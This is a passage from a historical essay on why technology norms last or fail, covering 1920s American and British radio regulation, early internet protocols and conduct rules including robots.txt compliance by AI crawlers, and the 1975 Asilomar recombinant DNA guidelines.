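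The most realistic alternative was an annual fee on receivers. Hoover estimated in early 1924 that broadcasting cost $5 million a year. Schwartz, in *Hoover and the Growth of Radio*, reports that Americans owned 1.5 million sets by 1923. With that many sets, a fee of about $3.30 each would have covered the cost if every owner had paid, or about $6.70 if only half had. Listeners who wrote to Hoover in favour of a fee suggested $2 or $3.

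Hoover rejected the idea. He thought a fee would be nearly impossible to collect and would slow radio's growth, and he distrusted anything that gave the government influence over programmes. Dempsey found no letters opposing a fee in Hoover's archive, and thinks the Commerce Department could probably have introduced a fee without much resistance. That seems optimistic, because people who write to a minister about a fee are not typical listeners, and Congress took until 1927 to pass even a licensing law that most of the industry wanted.

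### How "direct advertising" lost its meaning

Hoover never had the power to impose the ban. When a New York newspaper called on him to enforce the rules on advertising, an assistant replied that no federal official could suppress advertising, since Hoover's authority covered only interference between stations. The government never adopted the 1922 report as official policy, and the second conference, in 1923, left out any restriction on toll broadcasting.

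Only disapproval of advertising remained, and it weakened as most listeners put up with the advertisements. At the third conference, in 1924, Hoover said that direct advertising would be the quickest way to kill broadcasting. An AT&T representative told the same meeting that WEAF had begun to state plainly that sponsors were paying for programmes, and that listeners had not objected. A year later Atwater Kent, a radio manufacturer, surveyed 5,000 listeners. About 80 per cent replied, and only one in four respondents thought there was too much advertising.

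The fourth conference, in 1925, still condemned direct sales talk but left the matter to the industry. In 1930 the president of the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), Merlin Aylesworth, told senators that he opposed direct advertising, by which he meant "stating prices". Members of the 1922 conference had used the term for almost anything beyond a company's name. In 1931 NBC began to allow prices as well, so the rule against direct advertising no longer forbade anything.

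### How the public-interest rule became law

Hoover's control over wavelengths also depended partly on broadcasters' voluntary cooperation. He recalled in *Radio Gets A Policeman* (2025), a reminiscence from the 1950s republished by American Heritage, that broadcasters had agreed to treat him as an umpire, whatever their legal rights. The arrangement worked well enough to delay a proper law. Members of Congress told him, "It's working all right; why do you bother us?"

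Then a Chicago station owned by the Zenith company moved to a wavelength that Hoover had not assigned it. In April 1926 a federal court ruled for Zenith, and that summer the Justice Department advised Hoover that he could not assign wavelengths or limit stations' power or hours. Nearly 200 new stations started by the following February, and many broadcasters changed wavelength or increased their power as they pleased.

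The events of 1926 are an unusually good test of whether a norm needs an enforcer. The technology and costs of broadcasting hardly changed between spring and autumn, but the orderly use of wavelengths broke down. The stations' shared interest in avoiding interference was not enough to prevent this, because each could still gain by taking a better wavelength.

In February 1927, Congress passed a law that Senator Clarence Dill and Representative Wallace White had steered through. White had been one of the 13 members of the 1922 conference. The *United States Radio Act of 1927* (1927) created a Federal Radio Commission to grant licences if doing so would serve "public convenience, interest, or necessity". Broadcasting licences could last at most three years. The act also required stations to announce when someone had paid for a programme, so Congress had accepted paid broadcasting and asked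 only for disclosure. The Communications Act of 1934 kept the public-interest standard and transferred licensing to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

Broadcasters had more to gain from the public-interest rule than from the advertising ban, both proposed in 1922. A station that accepted the rule got a channel that the government would protect from interference, whereas giving up advertising meant losing its most promising source of income and getting nothing in return. The rule was also vague enough for people with opposite ideas about radio to support it.

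Under the 1927 law, broadcasters had to sign away any claim to own their wavelengths before they could get a licence. Private ownership had been a real possibility. Hoover recalled that many broadcasters claimed their channels as private property, and in November 1926 an Illinois judge protected a Chicago Tribune station from a newcomer largely because the Tribune had used the wavelength first. Hoover had opposed private ownership from the start. If he had welcomed it in 1922, American radio might have developed quite differently. His opposition mattered more than the wording of the public-interest rule, which Congress could have borrowed from utility law without him.

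In 1945 Hoover listed what the 1922 conference had achieved. The list, which Schwartz reproduces, begins with public ownership of the channels and does not include the advertising ban.

### Opposite policies under the same words

Within ten years, the public-interest standard was helping to protect the commercial system that the conference had tried to prevent, an early case of conversion. The conference's members had ranked stations run by governments and public institutions above those that sold time. But after the Radio Commission redistributed channels, power and hours, the number of non-profit stations fell from more than 200 in 1927 to 65 in 1934, according to Dempsey. When the Senate asked the commission in 1932 to examine advertising, it replied that limiting sponsors to simple announcements would reduce the quantity and quality of programmes for the public.

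Later regulators reversed each other while applying the same public-interest rule. In 1941 the FCC held that a station should not promote its owner's opinions. In 1949 it allowed stations to broadcast editorials if they also covered opposing views on controversial issues. In 1987 it stopped enforcing that requirement, known as the fairness doctrine, and argued that the public would be better served without it.

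In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), the economist Ronald Coase wrote that the public-interest standard "lacks any definite meaning" and that the commission's inconsistent decisions had kept it from acquiring one. Officials argued that the government had to choose broadcasters because wavelengths were scarce. Coase replied that land and labour are scarce too, and people allocate them by buying and selling. He argued that interference could be handled by defining property rights clearly, as the law does for neighbouring plots of land, and proposed that the government sell the right to use frequencies to the highest bidder.

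The Supreme Court had taken a more generous view in 1943, when it held that the standard was as concrete as such a complicated subject allowed. Federal officials still decide who may broadcast, for a limited time and on the ground of the public interest, so that part of the norm has survived for almost a century. But the guidance on what they should decide has changed so often that the founders' intentions now explain very little of it.

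### The dispute of 2026

On 28 May 2026 the FCC (2026) issued a notice reminding broadcasters of their public-interest obligations. It argues that because there are fewer television channels than people who want them, the government has to pick one licensee for each and exclude everyone else. The licensee pays nothing for a resource that companies buy for billions. A government auction of former television frequencies in 2017, of the general kind Coase had recommended, raised $19.8 billion. In return for the free licence, the FCC argues, a station must serve its local community, and courts have held that the power to license in the public interest includes the power to consider a station's programmes. The FCC warned that it could call in licences for early renewal, as it had done a month before with stations owned by the ABC network.

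In July, FCC chairman Brendan Carr defended these actions as an attempt to restore a neglected standard. He said broadcasters had "struck a deal with the American people" (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*).

Critics reply that Carr is using the standard to punish speech. Brookings' *The Trump FCC is leveraging public trust for political gain* (2026), published two months before the notice, objects that Carr had threatened stations' licences over their coverage of the Iran war, although the 1934 law forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts. Rachel Goodman, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls the standard a "loaded gun" and notes that the notice mentions the ban on censorship only in a footnote. She adds that Democrats have also been tempted to use the power against speech, and wants Congress to replace the standard with a short list of what the FCC may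 regulate. Coats's *Carr Defends Severs as Gomez Seeks Hard Limits on FCC* (2026) reports that Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, has also called for a defined standard.

On 25 November a federal district judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the FCC's early review of the licences of ABC's eight stations. She found that the review was retaliation for jokes, commentary and news coverage that President Trump disliked (NPR, *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump*, 2026). FCC chairman Carr has said that the review concerned possible racial discrimination in the diversity programmes of ABC's owner, Disney. *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reports that the licences were not due for review until at least October 2028 and that the FCC will appeal. The ruling is preliminary and based on retaliation, so it does not narrow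 the phrase "public interest".

Both sides could quote Hoover. He told the 1922 conference that the character of what stations transmitted mattered most, but later that year he refused to appoint a committee to supervise programmes, because he did not want the government to censor or influence them.

### Britain: a ban with an enforcer and an income

Britain had a legal control that the American ban lacked, a 1904 law that prohibited anyone from operating wireless equipment without a Post Office licence. When manufacturers applied in 1922 to start broadcasting, Post Office officials, who had seen American stations crowd the airwaves, pressed them to form a single company. The manufacturers agreed because they wanted programmes that would sell their sets and some protection from foreign competitors.

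The British Broadcasting Company began transmitting that November. Its money came from a royalty on radio sets and a share of an annual licence fee, and the Post Office barred it from taking payment for advertisements. Newspapers, which depended on advertising, welcomed the ban.

The fee was 10 shillings, about $2.20 in 1924, and the government and the company each took half. Peter Eckersley, the BBC's chief engineer, told Hoover's third conference that everyone who "made, bought, borrowed, stole, or otherwise got a receiver" had to buy a licence, "and, of course, everyone obeyed the law". The audience laughed, but Dempsey reports that Eckersley thought the system worked satisfactorily. The British example weakens Hoover's claim that nobody could collect such a fee, though the Post Office had a branch in almost every town and a legal power over receivers that the Commerce Department lacked.

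John Reith, the Scottish engineer often credited with keeping advertising off the BBC, can't have originated the ban or the fee, because he became general manager only in December 1922, after the Post Office and the manufacturers had agreed the main terms. In 1923 he sat on a government committee that recommended keeping advertising out, and he probably helped turn a commercial compromise into a principle.

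Reith had a stronger influence on what the BBC became. He argued that broadcasting should be a public service that raised its listeners' tastes, and he campaigned to replace the manufacturers' company with a public corporation, which took over in January 1927 under a royal charter. The manufacturers had less reason to resist by then, because the royalty on sets had ended and they mainly wanted to sell receivers. Without Reith, Britain would probably still have had a single broadcaster with a licence fee and no advertisements, but another manager might have accepted closer government control or given listeners more of what they already liked.

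The ban remained after Reith left in 1938. Commercial television began in 1955, but on a separate network whose companies then had their own reason to keep the BBC out of the advertising market. In 1986 a committee set up by Margaret Thatcher's government to examine the BBC's finances rejected advertising, although Thatcher favoured it. The BBC's domestic services still carry none. The BBC could afford to follow this norm for a century because the licence fee replaced most of the income it gave up.

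That replacement, a licence fee of £180 a year, is now under strain. Hibbs (2026), in *PM says TV licence fee must be "fair to everyone"*, reports that the BBC's director-general, Matt Brittin, has warned of a "spiral of decline" if the present model continues. One proposal would make subscribers to Netflix and similar services pay the fee too, and more than 600,000 people signed a petition against it. Timson (2026), in *Can Andy Burnham solve the BBC’s funding fix?*, reports that the proposal also split the cabinet and drew objections from the Trump administration, and that ministers have returned to the idea of a levy on every household.

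The BBC's current charter ends in December 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November 2026 that the government had not decided what should replace the present system. On 8 December the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, said the government had ruled out only general taxation and full-scale commercialisation, according to Inquisitr's *Lisa Nandy says UK considering household levy* (2026). The BBC would therefore not rely entirely on commercial income, but it might still carry some advertising.

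## The internet: protocols that lasted and rules of conduct that did not

The 1922 radio conference gives one example of a rule that lasted and one of a rule that failed. The internet gives many more of each. From 1969 to the mid-1990s, a fairly small community of researchers wrote most of its protocols, the technical rules that computers follow when they exchange data, and many of its rules of conduct. If coordination norms outlast restraint norms, the protocols should have survived, and the rules of conduct should have failed wherever following them cost money. This mostly happened, though a few restraints held.

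### Notes by graduate students

In 1969 the US Defense Department was funding the ARPANET, a network to link research computers. It connected only four by the end of that year, Steve Crocker recalls in *How the Internet Got Its Rules* (2009). Crocker was then a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles. He and a few others, most of them also students, had to work out how the machines would exchange data. They expected professionals to take over, and wrote down their ideas in the meantime. Crocker's ground rules were "that anyone could say anything and that nothing was official" (quoted in Living Internet, *Request For Comments (RFC's) History*). To make the point, he labelled each note a "Request for Comments", or RFC.

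*Instability and internet design* counts almost 750 of these notes by the students and their successors in the first ten years, and the series now has more than 9,000. Someone else in the group could easily have started a set of notes, but they might not have been as informal. The contractor that built the network's switching computers, or the professionals the students were waiting for, might have preferred to issue specifications and keep the discussion private.

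Jon Postel, a friend of Crocker's from the same laboratory, edited the series for nearly three decades until he died in 1998. Colleagues then took over and the series continued, so by then it did not depend on him. David Reed (2009), who worked on the early internet, pointed out that the RFC process is older than the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which now develops most internet standards, and called the IETF its "short-term host". But some organisation has always paid for an editor, so nobody knows whether the series would survive without a paid editor.

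Very few RFCs are still requests for comments, and many are finished standards that went through years of review. Crocker's rule that anyone could say anything now applies instead to Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which have no official standing.

### TCP/IP and its official rival

By the early 1970s several networks split data into small labelled packets, but a computer on one could not reach a computer on another. In 1974 Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published a design, later called TCP/IP, that left each network's internal workings unchanged. Machines now known as routers passed packets from one network to the next, and the sending computer resent any data the receiving computer did not acknowledge.

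Other people were close to the same answer. Louis Pouzin's Cyclades network in France already left reliable delivery to the computers at each end, and Cerf and Kahn drew on it. Xerox was developing its own way to join networks. In 1976 an international group of researchers agreed on a compromise between the American and European designs, but the Defense Department's research agency already had working TCP software and stayed with it. Without Cerf and Kahn, someone else would almost certainly have developed a similar protocol within a few years, though details such as the length of an address could have been different.

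The Defense Department could order changes to its own network, and it told every site to drop the older protocol by 1 January 1983. During 1982 the network's managers twice switched the old protocol off briefly to warn sites that had not yet changed over. The network's small size also helped, with 235 computers listed in May 1982.

The American government later tried and failed to move its agencies to a rival set of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The International Organization for Standardization began developing OSI in 1977, with support from European governments and telephone companies. From 1990 the American government required federal agencies to specify OSI when they bought networks, but the agencies mostly kept using TCP/IP, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. Universities had been getting TCP/IP with Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system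 since 1983, while the OSI committees were still finishing important parts of their design. By late 1990 the internet had more than 300,000 computers.

So the same government could change the protocol on a few hundred machines but not on a few hundred thousand. The failure is hard to explain on the organisational view, because OSI had far more official support. The installed base has also long delayed changes that the internet's own engineers wanted. The IETF published a replacement for the addressing part of TCP/IP in 1995, when it was clear that addresses would run out, but some 30 years later only about half of Google's users connect with it.

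### Postel's rule and Clark's slogan

Postel put a piece of advice into the TCP specification in 1980. Its usual form is "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept" (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023, *Maintaining Robust Protocols*). Early specifications were ambiguous and early programs had many faults, so a little tolerance kept the network running. Most programmers connecting mismatched machines would have been tolerant anyway, but Postel wrote a maxim that later engineers could cite.

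Following the rule was also in each programmer's interest, and this eventually caused trouble. If nine out of ten mail programs accept a badly written date, people who use the tenth lose messages and blame their own program, so its makers start accepting such dates too. The programmer who made the original mistake never finds out, and anyone who writes a new mail program has to allow for a mistake that isn't in any specification.

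Thomson (2018), in *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*, argued that the rule helps programs work together but can do damage in the long term. The draft's file name included the words "postel was wrong". The 2023 version, published as RFC 9413, is gentler. It accepts that some interpretations of the rule keep the internet healthy, and recommends that engineers keep revising specifications and repairing programs so that there are fewer faults to tolerate. By then Postel's rule had lasted more than 40 years. It probably would have lasted as long even if Thomson's criticism had been right from the start, because a programmer who became strict alone would only have annoyed users.

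The internet's best-known governance norm came out of the fight with OSI. In June 1992 the board that oversaw internet standards favoured basing the next version of internet addressing on an OSI protocol, which infuriated many of the IETF's engineers. At their meeting the next month, David Clark, who had led the internet's technical design in the 1980s, told them "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code."

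The engineers already worked roughly this way, so Clark was describing a practice more than starting one. As a result of the revolt, the board lost its authority to approve standards, and committees of volunteers, drawn largely by lot, began to choose the IETF's leaders. Those procedures have helped to keep the norm in place. The norm has also lasted because the IETF cannot make anyone use a standard, so agreement among the people who will write the software matters more than a vote. For the same reason, the IETF is badly placed to impose restraints.

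### Why the web stayed free

Tim Berners-Lee proposed what became the World Wide Web in 1989 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its early rival was Gopher, a system of menus for finding documents, which programmers at the University of Minnesota released in 1991. Gopher was simpler to set up, and at the start of 1993 it carried much more traffic than the web.

In February 1993 the University of Minnesota said it would charge businesses to use its Gopher server software. On 30 April CERN gave up its rights in the web software so anyone could use, copy or change it for free. Berners-Lee and his colleague Robert Cailliau had pressed for this. About a year later, web traffic on the main American network overtook Gopher traffic.

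Gopher's fees probably helped the web, though nobody can say how much. Berners-Lee thought they scared companies away from Gopher. But 1993 also brought Mosaic, a web browser that was easy to install and showed pictures alongside text. Gopher's traffic kept growing after the announcement, though much more slowly than the web's.

Several groups were trying to build a popular hypertext system for the internet, so somebody else would have succeeded before long. CERN's decision to give the Web away was less inevitable, as Minnesota's choice shows. It was a restraint, because CERN gave up possible income, and it lasted partly because CERN put the code in the public domain. No later director could reverse that, as one could have reversed a promise not to charge. It helped that CERN was a physics laboratory with no software business to protect.

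The release covered only CERN's own code, so companies could still have claimed patents on later web standards. Berners-Lee founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 1994 to maintain those standards. Since 2004, W3C members have been contractually required to license the patents needed for the standards free of charge, with some exceptions.

### Commercial traffic and mass advertising

In the late 1980s the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, ran NSFNET, the internet's main long-distance network in the United States. The Foundation's rules restricted the network to research and education and excluded most private business. Companies that wanted to sell internet access built their own lines, and in 1991 three of them linked their networks so that commercial traffic could avoid NSFNET. Congress loosened the rules in 1992, and the Foundation closed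 its network in April 1995.

The ban lasted about a decade, until the subsidy that supported it ended. It did not entirely fail as a norm, because the Foundation's managers wanted private carriers to take over, and the ban gave those carriers their first customers.

Users had a broader custom against unsolicited advertising. In 1978 a salesman at Digital Equipment Corporation emailed about 400 ARPANET users an invitation to see its new computers. The network's managers reprimanded the company, and hardly anyone tried it again for the next 15 years. Everyone on the network had access through a job or a university place, and somebody could take that access away.

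On 12 April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, immigration lawyers in Arizona, advertised their services to more than 5,000 discussion groups on Usenet, a worldwide message board. Readers sent so many complaints that the mail computers at the couple's internet provider crashed repeatedly, and the provider closed their account. A Norwegian programmer wrote software to delete their messages. Canter and Siegel said the advertisement had brought in about $100,000 at almost no cost, and they wrote a book telling others how to do the same. Tennessee disbarred Canter three years later, partly because of the advertisement.

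The custom would have collapsed even without them. Somebody had already posted a religious warning to nearly every Usenet group that January, and online services were bringing in hundreds of thousands of newcomers who had never learned the custom and could get another account if they lost one. As with radio advertising in the 1920s, the more people held back, the more attention the first person to break the custom could get. Most people still dislike spam as much as the early users did, but that doesn't stop anyone from sending it, so email users now rely on filters and lists of blocked senders.

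### Cookies and privacy signals

Lou Montulli, a programmer at the browser company Netscape, invented the cookie in 1994. A cookie is a small piece of text that a website asks a browser to store and send back on later visits, so that the site can remember, for example, what is in a shopping basket. A page may also contain an advertisement that comes from another company's computers. That company can set its own cookie and recognise the same browser on every other site that carries its advertisements, a practice called third-party tracking.

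Montulli and David Kristol of Bell Labs wrote the IETF's first cookie standard, RFC 2109, which appeared in February 1997. It required browsers to block third-party cookies unless the user chose otherwise. Advertising companies objected, and Netscape and Microsoft, whose browsers almost everyone used, left third-party cookies switched on, even though Montulli worked at Netscape. The IETF kept a form of the rule in a revised standard in 2000. In 2011 it dropped the rule and published a description of how cookies actually worked, which let browser makers decide whether to block third-party cookies.

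RFC 2109 is the closest internet parallel to the 1922 radio report, because it put a coordination norm and a restraint norm into one document. The parallel is imperfect, because neither the technical improvements in the standard nor its privacy rule was widely adopted. Cookies spread everywhere, but websites largely kept to Netscape's original format. The technical improvements came too late, like General Electric's 40-cycle system. The privacy rule also came too late, and the firms it addressed would have angered their paying customers by following it.

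Some browser makers adopted the restraint later. Apple, which earns most of its money from devices, blocked most third-party cookies in Safari from the beginning and all of them starting in 2020. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, promised in 2020 to remove them from Chrome within two years but abandoned the plan in 2024. Mozilla got most of its money from Google and still began blocking known trackers by default in 2019, so income doesn't fully explain these choices.

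In 2009, privacy researchers proposed that browsers send a short signal, Do Not Track, with each request, asking websites not to track the user. The Federal Trade Commission supported the idea and the main browsers added it, but websites did not have to obey it. Advertisers and privacy advocates argued at the W3C for years about what "tracking" meant. When Microsoft announced in 2012 that it would turn the signal on by default, advertisers said they would ignore it because it no longer expressed a user's choice. The W3C closed the working group in January 2019, and Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in 2025.

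Global Privacy Control, which another group launched in 2020, is technically almost the same. A browser sends a one-character signal that asks a site not to sell or share the user's data. But California treats the signal as a legally binding request. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it, among other things, of ignoring the signal. Colorado and several other states also require companies to honour it, and from January 2027 California will require browsers to offer such a signal.

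Comparing Do Not Track with Global Privacy Control isolates the effect of enforcement unusually well, because the technology, the industry and some of the people were the same. However, Global Privacy Control is a narrower request than Do Not Track was, which may have made it easier for legislators to accept. It is also binding only where a law supports it, so companies can lawfully ignore it for visitors from most of the world.

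### A voluntary rule for crawlers

Crawlers are programs that visit web pages automatically, for instance to build a search engine's index. In 1994 Martijn Koster, a Dutch software developer, proposed on a mailing list that each website could publish a text file, robots.txt, listing the pages that crawlers should not visit. The novelist Charles Stross, then a programmer, has said he provoked the idea by writing a crawler that overwhelmed Koster's server.

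Koster had no power over anybody's crawler, and the file did not become a formal IETF standard until September 2022. The large search engines still followed it for decades. They benefited because it steered their crawlers away from useless pages and gave site owners less reason to block them, while site owners gained visitors. For search engines, the rule worked much more like coordination than restraint. Given how much trouble early crawlers caused, someone else would surely have proposed a similar file, though perhaps not one so simple. Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt* finds that three in four of the world's top sites publish a robots.txt file, and that few of those files name individual crawlers.

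AI companies changed the exchange between websites and the companies that crawl them, because a company that collects pages to train a model or answer questions in a chatbot may send the site few visitors in return. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports that the analytics firm TollBit found AI tools supplied about 0.12 per cent of publishers' referrals from other sites in late 2025, while Google supplied roughly 80 per cent. According to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*, European publishers got one human visit from AI applications for every 179 visits by AI bots in the first half of 2026.

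Publishers responded by using the file to block AI crawlers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that about 75 per cent of the publishers in its sample blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point from mid-2023 onwards. Blocking is less common among popular websites in general. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) looked at the 10,000 most popular websites on 25 November 2026 and could read the file on 6,368 of them. Of these, 16.8 per cent blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, but only 6.7 per cent blocked the crawler for ChatGPT's search results. AnswerIndex had first put the GPTBot figure at 25.2 per cent because it counted sites that refused to provide the file as blocking every crawler.

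### How often AI crawlers comply

The answer depends heavily on which bots one counts. Liu et al. (2025) tested AI crawlers on websites they controlled, which is the most reliable method because they knew exactly what instructions each file contained. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that, in these tests, the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the non-profit Common Crawl followed the instructions.

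TollBit, which monitors traffic on publishers' live sites, has found much more non-compliance. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26 per cent of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, up from about 3.3 per cent earlier. By the fourth quarter, Digiday reports, the figure was 30 per cent overall and 42 per cent for ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* gives a figure of about 15 per cent for the first half of 2026, but it covers only page-fetching bots on European sites, so it doesn't show that compliance improved.

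Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, based on more than 5,000 websites, reports that bots follow robots.txt 98.5 per cent of the time. This may be compatible with TollBit's findings, because Known Agents counts every kind of bot, and AI assistants that fetch pages for users make up only 3.8 per cent of its bot traffic. If those assistants broke the rules 42 per cent of the time and other bots never did, the overall violation rate would be 0.038 × 0.42, or about 1.6 per cent, which leaves 98.4 per cent compliance. The two firms use different sites and methods, so the close match is partly luck, but a high average can still hide a group of bots that often ignores the file.

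Both firms sell tools for managing bots, and TollBit benefits if publishers are worried because it charges AI companies for access on their behalf. The counts could also be too high or too low. Some bots give a false name, so a well-behaved company may be blamed for an impostor, as *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) notes in its review of earlier studies. Other bots pass as human visitors and are not counted.

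Much of the dispute is about whether robots.txt covers bots that fetch a page at a user's request. OpenAI says in its documentation that the file may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person asked for the page. Perplexity, an AI search company, says much the same about its own fetching bot. This argument has some merit, since nobody expects an ordinary browser to consult the file. But a site owner loses the visit whether or not a user sent the bot, and Anthropic says that all three of its bots follow the file, including the one that acts for users. TollBit counts any request for a forbidden page as a violation.

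The wording of Koster's rule hasn't changed, but companies dispute whether it covers bots that fetch pages to answer questions, and these bots account for a growing share of traffic. In TollBit's data, their visits rose by around 33 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while training crawls fell by around 15 per cent.

Site owners have started to use barriers as well as requests, as email users did with spam. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can turn away bots it recognises before they reach a site. Since 15 September 2026, its default for new customers has been to block AI training crawlers and AI agents on pages with advertisements and to let search crawlers through.

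### The attempt to write a successor

In early 2025 the IETF set up a working group, AI Preferences, to give website owners a standard way to state how AI companies may use their content. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* describes two planned documents, one to define the terms and another to explain how to attach them to a page, through robots.txt or otherwise. The group does not aim to create a technical way to enforce these preferences.

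The group has struggled to agree on definitions, and at one stage it removed the most contested terms, on search and AI output, from its drafts. Its target for both documents was August 2026, but that month's version of the vocabulary, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), still carried a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus. According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), by November the group had nearly settled what "AI training" means and, after more heated argument, had mostly agreed on "search". It was still arguing about the use of pages to answer questions after a model has been trained. Rough consensus is hard to reach here because publishers and AI companies want opposite things, whereas the people who argued over packet formats seldom did.

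Four large companies then went ahead with a narrower proposal. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* letting sites write a robots.txt rule that names a purpose, AI training, instead of a crawler. One entry would then cover every participating company, so sites would not have to keep adding new crawlers to a list. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support the same day. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will follow the signal from 1 February 2027 and Google plans to do so early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given no exact date.

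Kelley's draft is ten pages long and has no more official standing than Crocker's first note had. Cooper thinks it could still become the standard in practice because the four companies include the largest in search and AI. If it does, the companies it restrains will have had a large part in choosing its scope. The draft has a signal for training but none for search or for fetching pages to answer a question, although Google says it will also apply the training signal to Gemini answers that draw on web pages.

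The proposal may have more legal support than robots.txt had in its first decades. Most of the largest American and European model companies have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Cooper notes that signatories commit to follow websites' machine-readable preferences. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so a company that signed it and then ignored the signal would have to answer to a regulator.

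## Recombinant DNA: what the Asilomar scientists fixed and what was undone

People stopped following most of the internet's rules of conduct once doing so cost them money. Molecular biologists were at first better at keeping theirs. In July 1974, 11 of them asked scientists everywhere to postpone some of the most promising experiments in their field, and *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone complied. The pause was short, but some of the rules that replaced it are still in force 50 years later.

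Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources, often different species. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the new DNA each time it divides.

### From one deferred experiment to federal guidelines

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford University joined DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause cancer in animals, to DNA from the bacterium *E. coli*. The next step would have been to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected that this might be dangerous. Berg talked it over with colleagues and friends and dropped the experiment.

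Few laboratories could have repeated Berg's work at that point. In 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier method at a scientific conference that could combine DNA from any two organisms. The audience was excited and worried, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The Academy set up a committee chaired by Berg.

The committee published its answer as a letter in July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists to hold off on two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The signers included some of the people with the most to lose from a pause, such as Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had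 developed the method together. James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, also signed.

The pause was a restraint norm, and anyone who broke it would have faced no competition. But biologists gain little from results they don't publish, and publishing would have revealed the breach to a small field whose leaders had signed the letter. The committee had also proposed a conference to decide what should happen next, so nobody had to give up the experiments for good.

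That conference met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. About 150 people came, mostly scientists from many countries, along with some lawyers, journalists and government officials.

The organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. One working group still recommended an international treaty against military uses. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the participants mostly considered experiments they wanted to do themselves and ignored what companies might do with the technique.

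The debate was heated, and until the end the organisers expected no agreement. But the participants agreed on a scheme that matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. It had four levels, plus a class of experiments that nobody should do yet. At the lowest level, scientists wore laboratory coats and didn't eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks and showered on the way out.

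The scheme also relied on biological containment, which meant using bacteria meant to be too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This multiplied the protection that physical containment provided. If, to use invented numbers, one bacterium in a million escaped and one escaped bacterium in a million survived, only one in a trillion would do both. Grace reports that the weakened *E. coli* later proved hardier than its designers had believed. If one in a thousand escaped bacteria had survived in this example, the risk would have been a thousand times the estimate.

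Grading the precautions made agreement easier, because people who disagreed about the research's dangers could argue over which level an experiment belonged in rather than whether to allow it. Watson, who had soon changed his mind about the pause, still voted against the organisers' document, as did Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar scheme but stricter in places. Anyone who wanted NIH funding had to follow them. The NIH had also created a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which advised on new kinds of experiment and on changes to the rules.

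### The limits went and the procedures stayed

The pause ended within two years. The conference recommended that most of the work resume, and the 1976 guidelines set the conditions for it. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions or were exempt. Grace found that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

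The biologists' rules ended differently from the radio advertising ban, which stations dropped because it cost them money. The biologists had said from the start that they expected to loosen their rules as they learned more, and what they learned was reassuring. They already knew that mutant organisms tended to be weak, and they later found that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than they had seemed. Collingridge recommended roughly this kind of easily revised rule for technologies nobody yet understands.

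But the people judging the evidence also wanted to do the experiments. The evidence favored loosening the limits, which was also in their interest, so the episode can't show whether they would have kept the limits if the evidence had been mixed.

Graded containment and local review lasted much better. American laboratories still work at four biosafety levels, and each institution under the guidelines must have a biosafety committee to review its research. Both norms have outlasted the Asilomar scientists' control of them by decades. They are also much easier for biologists to work under than a ban, because a biologist who gets a committee's approval can go ahead, with some protection from blame if something goes wrong.

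The Asilomar group probably deserves more credit for the committees than for the containment levels. American health officials had already classified natural disease agents by hazard, so someone would likely have graded precautions for altered ones too. But the scare made biologists take the precautions seriously. Recombinant DNA had attracted researchers from other fields who had never been trained to handle microorganisms, and their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. Berg and the geneticist George Church both count safer laboratories among Asilomar's most important results.

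The conference also left scientists with the habit of meeting to write rules for their own field. This is harder to test than a safety level, because nobody has to do it and the results vary. A similar attempt for stem-cell research failed, apparently because people disagreed about ethics more than about science. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017.

### How grants gave the rules force

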